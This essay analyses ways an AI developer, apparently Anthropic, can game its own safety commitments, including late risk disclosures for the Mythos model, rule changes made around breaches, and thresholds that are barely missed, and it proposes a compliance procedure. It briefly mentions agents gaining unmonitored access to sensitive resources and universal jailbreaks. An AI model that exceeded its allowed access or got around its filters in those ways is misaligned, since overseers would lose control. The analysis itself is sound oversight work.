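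| Several weeks before April 7 | Outside companies start using Mythos |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 takes effect |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos and publishes its risk discussion |

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and many partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos cited the rule when explaining why the company was publishing a risk discussion. The critic infers that Anthropic considered the model publicly deployed by April 7, although only selected organisations could use it. If that limited release counted as public deployment, the critic sees no principled reason to exclude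 the earlier release to partners.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, and in this case they could not. Anthropic might have copied the system card passage from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. On this reading, the release rule did not yet require a discussion from Anthropic. Another commenter rejected this defence, saying that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it does not want people to hold it to them. Courts often apply a similar principle when they interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it.

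The critic is less sure that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after staff first got access to Mythos. By the critic's count, the discussion was late only if Anthropic had determined by March 8 that the model was in scope. Anthropic may have decided later, or may never have considered Mythos in scope. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the critic does not know whether that increase is "significant".

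The critic also asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, whether Mythos was in scope. It replied that there was a strong case that Mythos was, because "above and beyond" already makes the comparison with earlier models, so even a small absolute risk could qualify. The critic thought this conclusion was too strong, because "significant" could easily mean a large increase in absolute terms.

Claude's analysis also quotes Anthropic as conceding that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed Mythos internally. That would innocently explain a late determination. But it would also mean that staff used the model before the company understood its risks, which is a good reason to require an early assessment.

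The timing also raised suspicion. A forum user, joanv, pointed out that Anthropic's new policy took effect the same day staff got access to Mythos. Anthropic apparently published its February Risk Report that day too, without covering the model. Another user replied that a company trying to keep Mythos out of the report would have waited until February 25 to deploy it. This is a good argument that the omission was not deliberate, but it does not show that Anthropic met either publication rule.

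The critic concludes that Anthropic "probably messed up" on public deployment but doubts that the details matter much for catastrophic risk. They matter mainly as evidence of whether the company can follow its own checklist. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly.

Later versions fixed only some of the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the comparison from the company's public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report. The critic notes that this change came too late to excuse a missed deadline in March. The version in force since July names the relevant risks, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, where version 3.0 relied on a confusing footnote. But the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its determination, and Anthropic still does not define public deployment.

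The July version also lets a Risk Report cover the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The report can therefore leave out a model that staff start using between that date and publication, although the separate 30-day rule still applies to that model. Anthropic has since reported on internal models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report discusses a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and the company does not plan to release it.

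The best countermeasure is to count the deadline from an event with a clear date, such as the first internal use of a model. The discussion of Mythos would then have been due by March 26. The drawback is that a developer must sometimes publish before it fully understands a model, so it needs to be able to correct what it published. Anthropic did this with Mythos, correcting several passages of its risk discussion three days after publishing it.

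### Changing the rule

A developer can also loosen a rule that it has broken or expects to break. Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, and that October it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Evaluations finished on the same schedule would now be almost three months early.

Running fewer evaluation rounds makes a developer's record look better even if its staff are no more punctual. If 5% of rounds finish late, a developer that runs four rounds a year will have a late one every five years on average. With two rounds a year, it will have one every ten years.

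However, Anthropic disclosed the delay when it announced the new six-month interval, and it judged the delay by the old interval. A company that wanted to hide the deviation could have extended the interval without mentioning the delay. Anthropic also kept the other trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that reached that increase before six months had passed would still need a test sooner.

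The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. On May 14, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect and narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company's stronger set of protections against theft. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

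Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without its filters. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the filters, than through theft of the model. The few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic's other main concern under the standard, sabotage by AI systems inside the company, generally did not depend on theft.

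These are reasonable arguments, but they do not explain the timing. Staff who were about to apply the standard may have read it closely for the first time and found a requirement they considered pointless, or one they could not meet before the launch. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating whether its security met the old wording.

A third change led to a public dispute when Claude Opus 4 came out. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not. Anthropic responded that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy lacked.

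Anthropic had announced in its changelog on March 31, 2025, that it was dropping the promise because capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. Obsolete complained that the main version history did not flag the removal, but later added that a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did discuss it. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", since the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process limits hasty changes, but the board can still approve a change because it suits the company.

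Supporters of such changes can argue that a company in a young field will write some bad rules and should correct them. Williams and Freund would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi points out that if developers could never relax a rule, they could never risk writing a strict one.

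But he also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. This worry fits May 2025 better than October 2024, when Anthropic at least told readers which rules it had broken before it replaced them.

To limit gaming through rule changes, a developer should judge each deviation by the rule in force when it occurred. If it loosens a rule shortly before a release, it should also publish whether the release would have complied with the old rule. The drawback is that a bad rule may stay in force a little longer. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's teams might have had to rush one more round of evaluations before the longer interval applied.

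### Splitting a breach into small deviations

Suppose testers leave out ten minor steps in an evaluation, and each omission lowers the model's score by half a point. If staff log and judge the omissions separately, all ten look trivial. But together they lower a score from 51% to 46%, which is below a 50% threshold.

Anthropic's noncompliance policy could allow this because it has no instruction for staff to combine related reports before deciding whether to notify the board promptly. The directors could still combine the reports when they get their quarterly updates.

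Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an example of how separate problems can add up. It has sections on the exposure of models' reasoning to graders, the training of a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and agents' unmonitored access to sensitive resources. There is no sign that Anthropic separated these problems to make them look smaller. They probably had different causes, and describing them in one document helps readers consider them together.

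A developer can counter splitting by regularly grouping its minor deviations by model, cause and affected safeguard. But it is hard to choose how broad the groups should be. If "human error" counts as a cause, almost every deviation will fall into the same group, which will always look serious. If the categories are too narrow, each deviation will be in a group of its own.

### Asking informally instead of reporting

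A rule that counts reports can miss a concern raised only in conversation. Anthropic lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, and it is unclear whether these count as reports in the board's quarterly updates. If they don't, a manager could keep a problem from the board by encouraging staff to ask about it informally and then reassuring them.

An informal option is useful because an engineer who is unsure whether a rule applies may not want to accuse a colleague in writing, and might say nothing without an easy way to ask. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has misused this option.

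A sensible compromise would be to log any inquiry that describes a specific possible deviation, without recording who asked. The board could also receive the number of inquiries and their subjects. Some employees would still hesitate to ask, especially in a small team where the subject alone could identify them.

### Relabelling a deviation as an approved exception

An approved exception normally doesn't count as a deviation, so staff who have already broken a rule may look for someone to approve it afterwards. They can also describe a lasting change as temporary. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that changes to its safety measures do not significantly increase risk, but it applies this only to "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes. It does not say how long a temporary change can last.

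Gaming a classification can also change who has to approve a risky decision. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If this argument plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. They could avoid the stricter process by presenting the argument as minor, though nothing published suggests that they have.

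An AI developer could require approval before staff deviate from a safety procedure, as drug trials do, and give each approval an expiry date, so that staff have to justify the deviation again if they still need it. This would slow down urgent work, so the developer would also need to exempt emergencies from prior approval, as the trials do.

Developers should also count their exceptions. As with NASA's shuttle waivers, the total can be worrying even if each one has a good justification.

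### Writing commitments too vague to break

A developer can never deviate from a commitment if nobody can say what would violate it. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious just because it cannot achieve them. To prove a violation, someone would have to show that the company had not tried hard enough. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks whether Anthropic presents its plans as public goals instead of commitments so that it cannot violate SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

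Anthropic gives a different reason. It wants the goals to be ambitious and intends to grade its progress on them in public. It also says it uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that differ from its policy, so it's not clear that vaguer goals would reduce its legal risk. And a goal can be specific without being binding. In April 2026 Anthropic reported launching several planned security research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the ongoing work.

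The critic of the Mythos release suggests that Anthropic define public deployment so that several disinterested observers would confidently agree on whether a given release counts. Such agreement is a good test for a commitment. Before adopting a rule, a developer could give five outsiders ten invented cases and rewrite the rule if they often disagree.

Precise rules are easier to satisfy without serving their purpose. They also become outdated sooner, so they fit better in the plan for each evaluation than in the general policy.

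### Staying just under a number

A precise threshold gives testers a target to stay below. Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards if a model solves at least half of a set of 100 tasks. If the model has a 55% chance of solving each task, it will score below 50% about 13% of the time by luck. Testers who run the evaluation three times and report only the lowest score can raise this chance to about 35% without falsifying any result, assuming the runs are independent.

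A developer can also influence the result by choosing whom to ask. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to judge how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, because the model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Each respondent therefore accounted for more than six percentage points. A company that wanted a low answer could survey sceptical colleagues or change the question. METR criticised the strength of the evidence and did not show that Anthropic had done either.

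In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which made the threshold's exact position less important.

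Other developers could similarly apply some of the stronger safeguards to any model that comes close to a threshold. They should also decide in advance how many runs to make, and publish all the results. But with a wider margin, some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need, which may slow their release or annoy their users.

### Over-reporting to hide what matters

A developer can comply with every reporting rule and still hide a breach by logging it among many trivial deviations. A director who has time to read 20 entries chosen at random has a 4% chance of seeing a particular breach in a log of 500 entries, compared with 40% in a log of 50.

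Even an honest report can be too long for most readers. According to thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. He was grateful for it and thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming problems it could have kept to itself, so its length is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide anything. But few directors or journalists will read that many pages closely every few months.

The obvious countermeasure is a short summary that lists the most serious deviations first. If the developer chooses which deviations to include, it can leave out the embarrassing ones, so an outside reviewer should be able to add items. The reviewer would have to read the whole log to do this, which takes time.

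### Combining the countermeasures

A developer could combine most of these countermeasures in one procedure:

1. Staff log a possible deviation within one working day of noticing it. The log records the time automatically, and nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.
2. The team responsible classifies the deviation as minor or important within three working days. If it misses this deadline, the deviation counts as important.
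3. A second person from outside the team classifies the deviation without seeing the first label. If they disagree, the stricter label applies until an independent reviewer decides.
4. If staff knowingly departed from a procedure without prior approval, the entry goes straight to the reviewer.
5. Once a month, the compliance office groups minor deviations by model, cause and affected safeguard, and classifies each group as if it were a single deviation.
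6. Every quarter, an outside auditor checks a random sample of the minor deviations.
7. Everyone applies the rule that was in force when the deviation happened.

The fourth step applies only if staff admit, or the records show, that they knew the rule and chose not to follow it. If that is in dispute, the other steps still apply.

For the sixth step, if 5% of the deviations classified as minor should have been classified as important, a sample of 60 minor deviations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. The auditor would also have to look for deviations that nobody logged.

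The paperwork does not have to be expensive. If two people each spend half an hour on every deviation and there are 500 a year, classification takes 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working time. Investigations and repeated tests would cost more. A delayed launch may cost the most, and it is also the main reason someone might try to avoid the procedure.

### An invented deviation from discovery to closure

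Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. The evaluation plan requires testers to collect 100 answers from the model to each of 200 hacking questions, and a question counts as solved if any answer is correct. If the model solves at least half the questions, it needs stronger safeguards. The testers run short of computing time and collect only 10 answers per question. The model solves 44% of the questions.

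On Monday an engineer asks in a chat channel whether ten answers are enough. The message describes a specific possible deviation, so a compliance officer logs it that day without the engineer's name. The three-day deadline starts at once, before anyone has agreed that there was a deviation.

On Tuesday the head of the testing team classifies the deviation as minor and attaches a manager's approval. The approval dates from Saturday, the day after the test, so it doesn't count. The testers admit they knew the plan required 100 answers. The case therefore goes straight to the independent reviewer, who informs the board.

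On Wednesday a second classifier, who has not seen the team's label, calls the deviation important. If the model answers a question correctly on 2% of attempts, that question would count as solved about 87% of the time with 100 attempts but only 18% of the time with 10, so a score of 44% could greatly understate the model's capability.

On Thursday the testing team changes its plan to require only ten answers. The team may have good reasons, but the change applies only to evaluations that have not yet begun. The reviewer therefore judges Friday's test by the old plan and orders a new test.

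Meanwhile, the compliance office finds two earlier entries in the log. The team had collected only 95 answers per question in one test and 90 in another, both times because it lacked computing time. Each deviation was rightly classified as minor on its own. Together with the latest case, they show that the shortage is getting worse, so the office asks the developer to repeat the test and fix the team's computing budget.

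The new test finishes the following Wednesday, and the model solves 47% of the questions, still below the threshold. The developer therefore releases the model on schedule with the planned safeguards. The deviation stays logged as important, because nobody could have known the result when the team chose to collect fewer answers.

The reviewer closes the case a week later, after the developer has reserved enough computing time for future evaluations and changed its testing software to reject scores based on fewer answers than the plan requires. The log keeps both original labels, the late approval, and the result of the second test, so the outside auditor can later check how the team and the reviewer handled the case.
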